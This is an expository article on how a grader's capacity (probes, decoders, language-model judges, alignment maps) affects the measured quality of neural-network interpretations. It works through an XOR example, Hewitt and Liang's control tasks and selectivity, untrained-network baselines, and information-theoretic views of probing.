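# How the grader's capacity affects the measured quality of an interpretation

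## What does it mean to grade an interpretation?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. A language model, for instance, takes in text as short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), and passes these vectors through its layers to predict the next token. An *activation* is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one position, and a *representation* is the set of these vectors over many inputs.

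These numbers come without labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. An interpretation is a claim about what the model has learned, for example that a certain layer marks which words are verbs, or that a certain pattern of activity stands for legal language. Researchers cannot check thousands of such claims by eye, so they usually have a second system check them. A *grader* is any system whose output becomes the score of an interpretation, and a *fidelity score* is a number meant to measure how well an interpretation matches the network it describes.

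The grader is a computing system, often a neural network. The score it gives therefore depends on both how much the interpretation gets right about the network being interpreted and how much the grader can do without help from that network.

### Four kinds of grader

A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of a frozen network, meaning one that no longer changes. Its score is usually the share of labels it predicts correctly. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activation's entries. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds one or more hidden layers, which let it compute more complicated functions. Linear probes were the early default, following work such as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

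A *decoder* translates between activations and descriptions. It outputs either a rebuilt activation, which researchers compare with the original, or text about the activation, which they compare with a known answer.

A *language-model judge* reads an explanation written in plain language and uses it to predict something, typically which passages of text will activate some part of the network. The score is how well these predictions match the network's real activity.

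A more ambitious kind of claim is that the network carries out a particular algorithm. To test such a claim, researchers use an *alignment map*, a function that takes in activations and outputs values for the algorithm's variables, such as the carried digit in a sum. They can then check whether the network's internal states behave as the algorithm requires.

Many of the descriptions that judges grade concern the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies these coefficients by the dictionary D to reconstruct the activation, so that h ≈ Dz. The quality of this reconstruction is another fidelity score. The entries of the dictionary are called *features*. (Barez and colleagues also use the word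 more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept.) A feature is only a direction in the space of activations, so a person or a language model still has to write down what it stands for.

### What a grader adds by itself

*Capacity* is what a grader can do by itself: the functions it can express, the labels it can memorise and the prior knowledge it can use. It is different from size. A linear probe can express very few kinds of function, but on activations with thousands of entries it has thousands of adjustable weights that can store labels. A language model not trained on the task has memorised none of the task's labels, but it can use what it learned from its training text.

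Capacity can raise a score in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

A grader can memorise labels. If the property is part of speech and the activation reveals only which word is present, a probe can learn a lookup table that maps "dog" to noun and "eat" to verb, and it will score well on any text made up of words from its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that when a representation is a lossless encoding, meaning that the whole input can be recovered from it, a flexible enough probe can learn any task given enough labelled examples.

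A grader can also compute the property from raw information in the activations. If an activation stores two numbers, an MLP probe can learn to report whether one is larger than the other, even if the network never compares them. Unlike a lookup table, this learned comparison carries over to new inputs, so a test on unseen examples will not reveal that the probe made the comparison rather than the network. Barez and colleagues distinguish between properties that can be computed from a representation and properties that the representation encodes.

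Prior knowledge matters most when the grader is a language model. For example, a decoder might receive an activation taken from the words "Eiffel Tower" and have to name the city. If it can recover the monument's name, it can answer "Paris" from its own training, whether or not the network under study had retrieved the city at that point. Similarly, a judge given a vague explanation, such as "legal language", fills in the details from its own prior knowledge of what lawyers write.

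Finally, a grader can adapt to the explainer it is trained with. This happens in natural language autoencoders, which train one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During training, the explainer may come to use wording that the grader can decode but that misleads other readers. The score then rises even though the explanation is no more accurate.

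The four can occur together, but not all of them apply to every grader. For example, a small probe that starts from random weights has no prior knowledge, and an off-the-shelf judge used unchanged cannot have adapted to the explainer.

### A worked example: exclusive-or

Suppose a network stores two bits, x₁ and x₂, as the two coordinates of an activation. The four possible activations, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), are equally common. We try three probes to read off the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

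| Activation | Exclusive-or | Logistic regression (probability of 1) | Best linear threshold | Small MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). When all three weights are zero, p is one half everywhere. The slope of the loss with respect to b is the average of p − y over the four points, where y is the correct label. The four differences are +½, −½, −½ and +½, so they cancel. For w₁, only the two points with x₁ = 1 count, and their differences, −½ and +½, also cancel. The same holds for w₂. Because the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single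 lowest point, and all three slopes are zero, these weights minimise it. Logistic regression therefore gives probability one half for every activation, which is what it would predict without the activation as input.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that logistic regression outputs a probability and becomes a classifier only when someone adds a threshold above which the answer counts as 1. Here all four points fall on the same side of any threshold, and two of the four answers are right.

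A linear rule can do better when it is chosen to maximise accuracy. The rule "answer 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than ½" is correct on three points and fails only on (1,1). Logistic regression can represent this rule but does not learn it, because the loss penalises confident mistakes. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −½, the model gives a probability of about 0.82 to the wrong answer at (1,1), and the average loss is about 0.78, compared with 0.69 for always predicting one half. Two probes from the same family of functions therefore reach 50% and 75% accuracy only because they optimise different things.

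No linear rule classifies all four XOR inputs correctly. Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026), in *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, derive a contradiction from the four inequalities that such a rule would have to satisfy. The weighted sums at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the weighted sums at (0,1) and (1,0). A perfect rule would need both sums in the first pair to be negative and both in the second to be positive, which is impossible because the two pairs have the same total.

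A small MLP with two hidden units does not have this limit. *Chapter 8*, from a set of university course notes on neural networks, gives exact weights. The first hidden unit switches on when x₁ + x₂ is at least ½, which means at least one bit is 1. The second switches on when x₁ + x₂ is at most 1½, which means the bits are not both 1. The output is 1 when both hidden units are on. The hidden units map (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point, (1,1), while (0,0) maps to (0,1) and (1,1) maps to (1,0). A straight line can now separate the classes, so the probe gets all four inputs right.

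Whether the representation contains the exclusive-or depends on what "contain" means. If it means that the activation determines the property, then the representation contains it, because the exclusive-or can be computed from the two bits. But by that standard, a representation contains everything that follows from its input, and the raw text contains as much as any layer of the network. If "contain" means that a weighted sum can read off the property, then the representation does not contain it. The linear threshold reaches 75% by computing a different property, whether at least one bit is 1, so its score does not show that the representation partly contains the exclusive-or.

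That 75% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the best linear threshold gets at least three of the four points right whatever the labels are. There are sixteen ways to label the points 0 or 1, and for fourteen of them a straight line can separate the 0s from the 1s. The best line gets three points right on the other two, exclusive-or and its complement. The MLP with two hidden units can fit all sixteen, so it could have scored perfectly on any labels, and nobody could tell from these four points whether it computes exclusive-or or has memorised four answers.

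Suppose a second network also stores the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate. Exclusive-or equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so a linear probe now classifies all four points correctly. A weaker grader, here the linear probe, can therefore be more informative. The MLP probe scores 100% on both networks, while the linear probe's scores differ because the second network has done an extra step of work.

The other graders' results also depend on their own abilities. An alignment map limited to weighted sums cannot produce an exclusive-or variable from the two bits, but one with a hidden layer can. A judge given the description "active when exactly one bit is 1" predicts correctly because it can already interpret the phrase. A decoder that has to rebuild the activation from the true statement "the bits differ" minimizes its average squared error by guessing (½,½), the midpoint of the two possibilities, (0,1)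 and (1,0). That is also the best guess without any statement, so the true statement does not reduce the decoder's error.

### Two errors

A score can mislead in two ways. *False credit* means crediting the model with something the grader supplied, and *missed structure* means overlooking something in the model that the grader cannot detect. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers often take good probing performance as a sign that the information is present and poor performance as a sign that it is absent. The first inference risks false credit, and the second risks missed structure. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes detect only linearly encoded properties, while sufficiently expressive probes can memorise arbitrary tasks regardless of the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence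 of absence, because it rules out only a linear encoding at the place where the researchers looked.

The exclusive-or example suggests that no choice of capacity can avoid both errors on its own. Call the network that stores two bits network A, and suppose that nothing in it ever combines them. Suppose also that a network B has already computed the property, y, and stores it using two coordinates. The first is an unrelated bit r, and the second is the exclusive-or of y and r. A later layer recovers y and uses it. The exclusive-or of B's two coordinates is y, so if both bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, network B produces the same four activations with the same labels as network A.

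Every probe must then give the two networks the same score. The MLP's 100% is accurate for network B but gives network A false credit, while the linear probe's failure is accurate for network A but misses structure in network B. To tell the networks apart, researchers have to look beyond this layer's activations, for instance at the earlier step where B computed y, or at how the later layers respond when someone changes the coordinates.

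## Has the probe read the representation or learned the task itself?

Researchers first chose linear probes to find out which properties are easy to read from a layer. An image classifier computes its answer from a weighted sum of the last layer's entries, so training pushes that layer towards activations that a weighted sum can separate. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on the earlier layers and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once.

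MLP probes spread partly because they can find properties that linear probes miss, such as the one in network B of the exclusive-or example. They also tended to show the same trends as linear probes, so their extra flexibility seemed harmless. By 2019 they were at least as popular as linear probes in language research, according to Hewitt and Liang. But a probe is meant to measure the representation, and one with a thousand hidden units and 40,000 labelled sentences can learn a great deal itself. Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure how much a probe learns in this way.

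### How a control task works

The test case was ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that represent each word in its context. The labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with parts of speech and grammatical structure.

The real task is to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Hewitt and Liang built the control task by drawing one tag at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary (each word type). Every occurrence of the word then has that tag, regardless of its role in the sentence. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition and "eat" as a number. They drew the tags at roughly the same frequencies as in the real task, so that guessing common tags would be about as accurate in both.

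The second task, dependency edge prediction, is to find each word's grammatical parent. In "a black car", the parent of "black" is "car". The answer is a position in the sentence, so each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules for choosing a position: always the word itself, always the first word, or always the last word. A fixed position would not work as a random label because sentences differ in length.

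A probe can solve these tasks only by memorising. Each word type's label is drawn independently, so the label of "dog" doesn't help predict the label of "cat", and ELMo never saw the labels during its own training. The probe's weights must therefore store the link between word and label. The highest expected score is the share of test words whose type appeared in the probe's training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

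The labels are random, but each word keeps the same label from training to test. A memorised list of words and their labels therefore works on new sentences, as it does for real part-of-speech tags, so overfitting may not produce the usual gap between training and test scores.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, with a separate probe of the same design trained on each. If the probes score 97% on the real task and 71% on the control task, the selectivity is 26 points.

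### What the control tasks revealed

The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent. The default MLP probes have 1,000 units in each hidden layer. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by combining their vectors through a single weight matrix. Weight decay penalizes large weights.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
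| Part of speech | Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear, weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
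| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers, default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part of speech, the default MLP scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than twenty points higher on the control. The control result shows that the MLP could have memorised the real tags, though not that it did, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. The linear probe has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it learned arbitrary tags well enough to get 71% of them right.

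On dependency edges, the MLP with one hidden layer learned the control task's arbitrary rules slightly better than English grammar. This is partly because the real task is harder. Finding a word's parent requires comparing words, while the control task requires only learning which of three rules applies to each word. A selectivity of 5 on one task and 20 on another therefore does not mean that the model represents the second property better. Hewitt and Liang infer from the MLPs' higher accuracy that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax. They may be right, but the most accurate MLPs also score high on the control task, so some of the gain may come from the probe learning the task itself.

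Several ways of restricting the probe raised its selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the part-of-speech MLP's accuracy by 0.1 points and its control score by 12 points. Weight decay helped most on dependency edges, though only at the right strength. Training on less data, down to 400 sentences, raised selectivity on part of speech, presumably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than learning a separate entry for every word. On dependency edges, training on less data reduced accuracy too much.

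Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, was the most popular restriction at the time, but it did not reliably improve the selectivity of MLPs. At a rate of 0.4, the part-of-speech MLP's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, though the paper's running text mistakenly gives 16.7 as the figure for the default probe.

Control tasks are designed to detect memorising, but a probe can raise a score in other ways, such as by doing part of the computation itself. Suppose that network A from the exclusive-or example, which stores two bits and never combines them, also has activations that identify one of tens of thousands of words. An MLP probe with a few hidden units can compute the exclusive-or, but it has too few weights to store a random label for every word. Its selectivity would be high, and the network would still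 get credit for the exclusive-or that the probe computed.

Hewitt and Liang found a hint of this in their probes' mistakes. The MLP often mislabelled singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, and the linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the MLP detected the plural ending and the fact that the word is a name separately, then combined the two itself.

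### Comparing layers, and comparing with an untrained network

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and measured selectivity as well as accuracy. They also tested an untrained network that mixes ELMo's context-free word vectors using random weights.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
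|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, accuracy is 0.6 points higher on layer 1, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that because layer 1 is closer to the input, a probe can more easily identify the word and use that to predict the tag. They reason that word identity is harder to recover from layer 2, so the probe must be using more context to reach nearly the same accuracy. They offer this as an alternative hypothesis and do not claim that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. The pattern is less uniform than their text suggests, since for dependency edges the bilinear probe is slightly less selective on layer 2 (6.2) than on layer 1 (6.7).

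The untrained network is an older kind of control, which keeps the real labels and replaces the representation. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that probes tagged words almost as accurately from untrained networks as from trained ones. The trained networks did clearly better only when the probe had less training data. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to name nearby words, which was easiest from the untrained networks. They concluded that the trained networks' advantage in tagging came from linguistic properties rather than easier memorising.

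A control task measures how much this probe could memorise from this representation, while an untrained network shows how much of the score was available before the network learned anything. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer adds almost nothing to random mixing (96.6 against 96.3 with the linear probe, and 97.0 against 97.1 with the MLP), but the two differ in selectivity.

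*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses untrained networks as the baseline for a statistical test. The test gives the network new random weights B times, trains a probe on each random copy, and counts how many of these probes score at least as well as the probe on the trained network. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(B + 1), so with 100 copies the smallest possible value is about 0.01. In the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For part of speech, the test found a difference only in the middle layers.

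The other layers of BERT may still contain information about parts of speech. As the paper points out, much of that information is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and it survives a pass through random layers. The test measures what training has added. The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. In a further experiment, on the small language model Pythia-160M, the copies kept their trained embeddings and had random weights only in later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted the coordinates of named places with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. By the last random layer, R² had fallen to about 0.38, clearly below its value at the last trained layer.

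### Does selectivity isolate the probe?

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran both controls on the same probes and got opposite results. They probed GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with logistic regression, an MLP and their own method. Instead of training a classifier on the activations, their method learns a prefix, a set of vectors placed in front of the input, that leads GPT-2 itself to output the label.

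| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: control | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On a GPT-2 with random weights, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while the MLP reaches 48%, so by this measure prompting learns the least by itself. On the trained GPT-2, however, prompting has the highest control score and therefore the lowest selectivity, at 19.80 points, compared with 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for logistic regression.

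Li and colleagues trace the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, the control score would be the same whatever representation the probe receives. But all three control scores drop when GPT-2's weights are random, and the score for prompting drops from 74% to 8%. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

The objection is correct. The probe stores the random labels, but to look one up it must first recognise the word, and how easily it can do so depends on the activations. The direction of the effect can also vary. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in the ELMo table gives control-task scores for the linear probe of 75.7 on the untrained network, 71.2 on layer 1 and 65.2 on layer 2. Memorising was therefore easiest on the untrained network, the reverse of the GPT-2 result. A likely reason is that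 Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights.

Hewitt and Liang had in effect already conceded the point. Their layer comparison relies on word identity being easier to read from one layer than from another, and they describe a probe as a craftsperson whose results depend on the materials as well as on skill. The objection rules out treating selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. Comparing a linear probe with an MLP on the same activations is still informative, but ranking prompting against them is much less so, because prompting operates inside the network and random weights disable the method along with the representation. Li and colleagues note that prompting is not simply a less expressive probe, since it is the best of the three on the trained model and the worst on the random one.

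### Controls in recent work

Some recent studies use Hewitt and Liang's original method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives each distinct word in a part-of-speech dataset a random tag. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a study of word embeddings in large language models, reports control accuracy well below real accuracy on all five of its tasks.

Selectivity figures from different studies are hard to compare, though. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* that an MLP probe scored 96% on part of speech and 63% on the control. That is a selectivity of 33 points, compared with 4.5 for Hewitt and Liang's default MLP. But they used a different model and only 17 tags. They also stopped training the control probe after as many steps as the real task had needed, and memorising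 a word list may take longer.

In one task from *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes had to name an object's colour, and an answer counted as correct if the right word was among the probe's top ten guesses. MLP probes on all six models scored at least 0.82, enough to count the property as decodable. But the control probes did as well or better (0.882 against 0.824 on one Llama model), so the paper rejected all six results. With only about eight colours in the label set, a probe can fill its ten guesses with common colour words and hardly use the activation.

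Other studies have kept the random labels but dropped the link to word types. The survey by Barez and colleagues recommends control tasks as a reporting standard and describes them as random labels on inputs. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) presents a software tool that by default gives each example its own random label, although the paper's demonstration uses Hewitt and Liang's version. *To See or To Please* (2026) applies this kind of control to models that process images and text. Its random-label probes average about 48% across layers on a two-way choice, while the real probes peak at 99% or more.

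Testing a probe on random labels is a much weaker check than it looks. If every example has its own random label, nothing the probe memorises in training can help on new examples, and even an enormous MLP will score at chance. The control can expose a faulty experiment, such as one with the same examples in the training and test sets, but it cannot measure how much the probe is able to memorise. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video models, makes the same criticism of another common control, probing the input to the first layer. At the position the study probes, that input is the same token for both versions of each item, so the probe must score exactly 0.500. The paper reports this score as a check that the experiment is set up correctly and warns against offering it as evidence.

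A better adaptation starts from whatever the probe could exploit in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early positions work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, just as a word-level control gives one to each word. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position, so that a probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. *Excess Separability*, which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, pairs random labels with the strongest classifier it can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

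*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity through the training of two Pythia models. The control scores hardly move while the real scores rise, so for many properties the selectivity curve is just the accuracy curve shifted up or down. The steady control scores do not answer Li and colleagues, even though the representation changes a great deal during training. The control probes cannot predict labels for words they have not seen, so their scores would stay near the floor anyway. For two properties of grammatical structure, selectivity is negative throughout training, and the paper advises caution in reading those results.

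There can be good reasons to leave out control tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes how language models count characters, argues that they do not apply to its set-up because no word appears in both the training and the test data, so memorising words would not help the probe. The paper also argues that its probe is linear, but this is a weaker reason because Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 71% accuracy on random tags. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies directions that researchers find by subtracting the average activation of one set of prompts from that of another. Such a direction is not trained on the examples it later scores, so capacity matters less, and random labels are not the only control available. The paper still criticises this line of work for lacking the discipline that control tasks brought to probing.

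Using a new set of words or a simple probe does not show that the network did any work beyond copying its input. To test for that, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probes with a floor, the score that classifiers or regressors reach from a simple description of the input, without access to the network. For text, this description usually consists of counts of short character or word sequences. Garg applied the method to well-known published results, including probes that predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. For places around the world, the names alone give an R² of 0.61, and the published probes score considerably higher. For places in New York City, the names alone give 0.33, while the published probes score 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest, so they may be reading little more than borough names and street numbers.

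On some datasets, a classifier given only the text can also predict whether a statement is true. It is 97% to 99% accurate on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. The evidence that a probe reads the representation is much stronger when the probe has to transfer to a different kind of statement. After training on those number statements, the text classifier is at chance on Spanish–English translations (49%), while the published probes reach 97%. Published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status score 94% to 98%, but a classifier given only the conversation scores 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, and Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents the attributes.

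## How can the probe's complexity be counted in the score?

A network computes its activations from its input, so the activations can't contain information about a property that isn't already in the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) used this fact to argue against any restriction on probes. It concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, and also that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the network. Other researchers avoid the second conclusion by limiting what the probe can compute or by penalizing its complexity.

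### Why an unlimited probe measures the input

The entropy H(T) of a property T measures the uncertainty about its value in bits. It is the average of −log₂(probability of the value that occurs), which is 1 bit for a fair coin. H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains once the representation R is known. The difference, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), is the mutual information between T and R. Pimentel and colleagues propose that probing should estimate it.

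Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but every probe puts an upper limit on it. A probe's cross-entropy loss equals H(T | R) + KL(p‖q), where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true ones p and is never negative. H(T) minus the loss is therefore at most the true mutual information, and it gets closer to that value as the loss falls. On this view, the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complex it is.

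The next step uses the data-processing inequality, which states that no function of some data has more mutual information with T than the data themselves. Pimentel and colleagues assume that the language model BERT never gives the same vector to two different sentences or positions. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence S from its vectors. Applying the inequality in both directions gives

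I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S),

so the vectors hold exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would get the same score from any layer that keeps all sentences apart, and from the raw text.

Pimentel and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that there are far more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share one. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-2 and Llama. With probability one over the random choice of starting weights, different prompts lead to different vectors at the last token, both before and after training. The theorem does not cover BERT, which has a different design. The researchers also made about 5 billion comparisons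 between prompts and found no two with the same vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations. It goes through the positions in order, runs the network on candidate tokens, and keeps the token whose activation matches. On GPT-2 Small it recovered every token of 100 prompts. A grader could run this algorithm first and pass the recovered text to any software that labels parts of speech, but its score would then measure only how good that software is. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is still present when a probe fails. By the same reasoning, a powerful probe's success is no evidence that the network did anything useful with its input.

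One exception to this applies to decoder-only models. Their activations depend only on the text so far, so the activation at "love" in "love is blind" cannot reflect the two words that follow. If a property depends on later words, information about it can really be absent from the activation.

Pimentel and colleagues also estimated mutual information using multilingual BERT and eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes and kept the best. They compared BERT with two codes that identify a word but ignore its context: fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector learned from a large body of text, and a one-hot code, which gives each word its own entry in a list. English part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT, 0.39 with fastText and 0.64 with one-hot codes. For naming the grammatical relation between two words,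 BERT's advantage over fastText was at most 12% of the total entropy.

For part of speech, BERT's estimated advantage over fastText was zero or negative in six of the eleven languages. In theory the advantage cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data. In English, the fastText and one-hot codes should hold the same information about a word's tag, because both identify the word, yet their estimates differ by 0.25 bits, which is more than BERT's 0.16-bit lead over fastText. So even with the best of 50 probes, the estimates partly reflect how easy each code is to learn from. Pimentel and colleagues call for a definition of this "ease of extraction" but do not offer one.

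### Is learning the task different from reading it?

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe reads linguistic structure from the representation or learns the task itself. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended it by rearranging the same equation:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p‖q).

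A low loss can come from high mutual information, which is a property of the representation, or from a low divergence, which means that the probe has learned the task well. If Pimentel and colleagues' assumption holds, mutual information is the same for every layer that gives different inputs different representations. Any difference in loss between those layers then comes from the divergence, which their theory treats as estimation error.

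Zhu and Rudzicz go on to argue that control tasks are equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' own baseline, which keeps the real labels and replaces the representation with a less informative one. If researchers measure both in cross-entropy, the errors have the same form, a difference between two divergences. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because each word type has a fixed label and the activation reveals the word. Without that assumption, the control loss minus the real loss comes to

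KL(control) − KL(real) − H(T | R).

The last term is the same for all layers that give different inputs different representations, so across those layers the difference reflects only how much worse the probe fits random labels than real ones. Selectivity then measures the relative ease of fitting the two kinds of labels and does not estimate information.

The experiments do not show equivalence either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 settings and ranked them by both criteria. The two rankings correlated at 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching from accuracy to cross-entropy within a single criterion gives correlations just as low (0.06 to 0.18). A more natural reading is that changing the criterion and switching from accuracy to cross-entropy each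 reorder the probes almost completely.

### Limiting what the probe can compute: usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of predictors. Each predictor f turns an activation x into a probability for every value of the property Y. It can also make a prediction without an activation, written f[∅]. The definitions are

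- H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that predictors in V can achieve or approach
- H_V(Y | ∅) = the same without the activation
- I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The last quantity is the usable information. The family V must allow its predictors to ignore the activation, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed spread of error, usable information equals R² times the variance of the property, so the R² of a linear probe is a form of usable information.

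In the exclusive-or example, predicting without the activation gives a log loss of 1 bit per label. The best logistic regression assigns probability one half everywhere, so its loss is also 1 bit, and the usable information for this linear family is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. An MLP with two hidden units can push the probability of the correct label as close to 1 as desired, so its loss approaches 0 and the usable information is 1 bit.

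Processing can raise usable information. When the network also stores the product x₁x₂, the usable information for logistic regression rises from 0 to 1 bit. Mutual information stays at 1 bit because x₁ and x₂ already determine the product. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original text, but ordinary language-processing methods can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply the same idea to training data and argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. A later layer can therefore have more usable information than the text, and a probe can measure the increase.

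The choice of family remains open, and "linear" is too vague to settle it. Consider predictors that draw a line through the activations and assign any probability to each side. For the exclusive-or, the best line separates (0,0) from the other three points. The predictor assigns probability 1 to a 0 on one side and probability two thirds to a 1 on the other. Its average log loss is ¾ × 0.918 = 0.69 bits, so the usable information is 0.31 bits. Logistic regression also draws a straight boundary, but its usable information is 0 bits.

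The definition also assumes the best predictor in the family, while an experiment uses whichever one training finds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the amount of usable information depends on a predictor's inductive biases (its tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others) as well as on what it can express. When the property is a number, the amount also depends on the units. The linear version multiplies R² by the variance, so expressing a distance in metres instead of kilometres makes the usable information a million times larger.

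The score also depends on the data. Conditional probing, a common variant, measures how much a probe improves when it receives the activation in addition to simpler baseline information. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect, which requires estimating how much the true effects vary between studies. The baseline was the size of each study's measurement error. On new data dominated by measurement error, a linear probe's gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, as if the representation had got worse.

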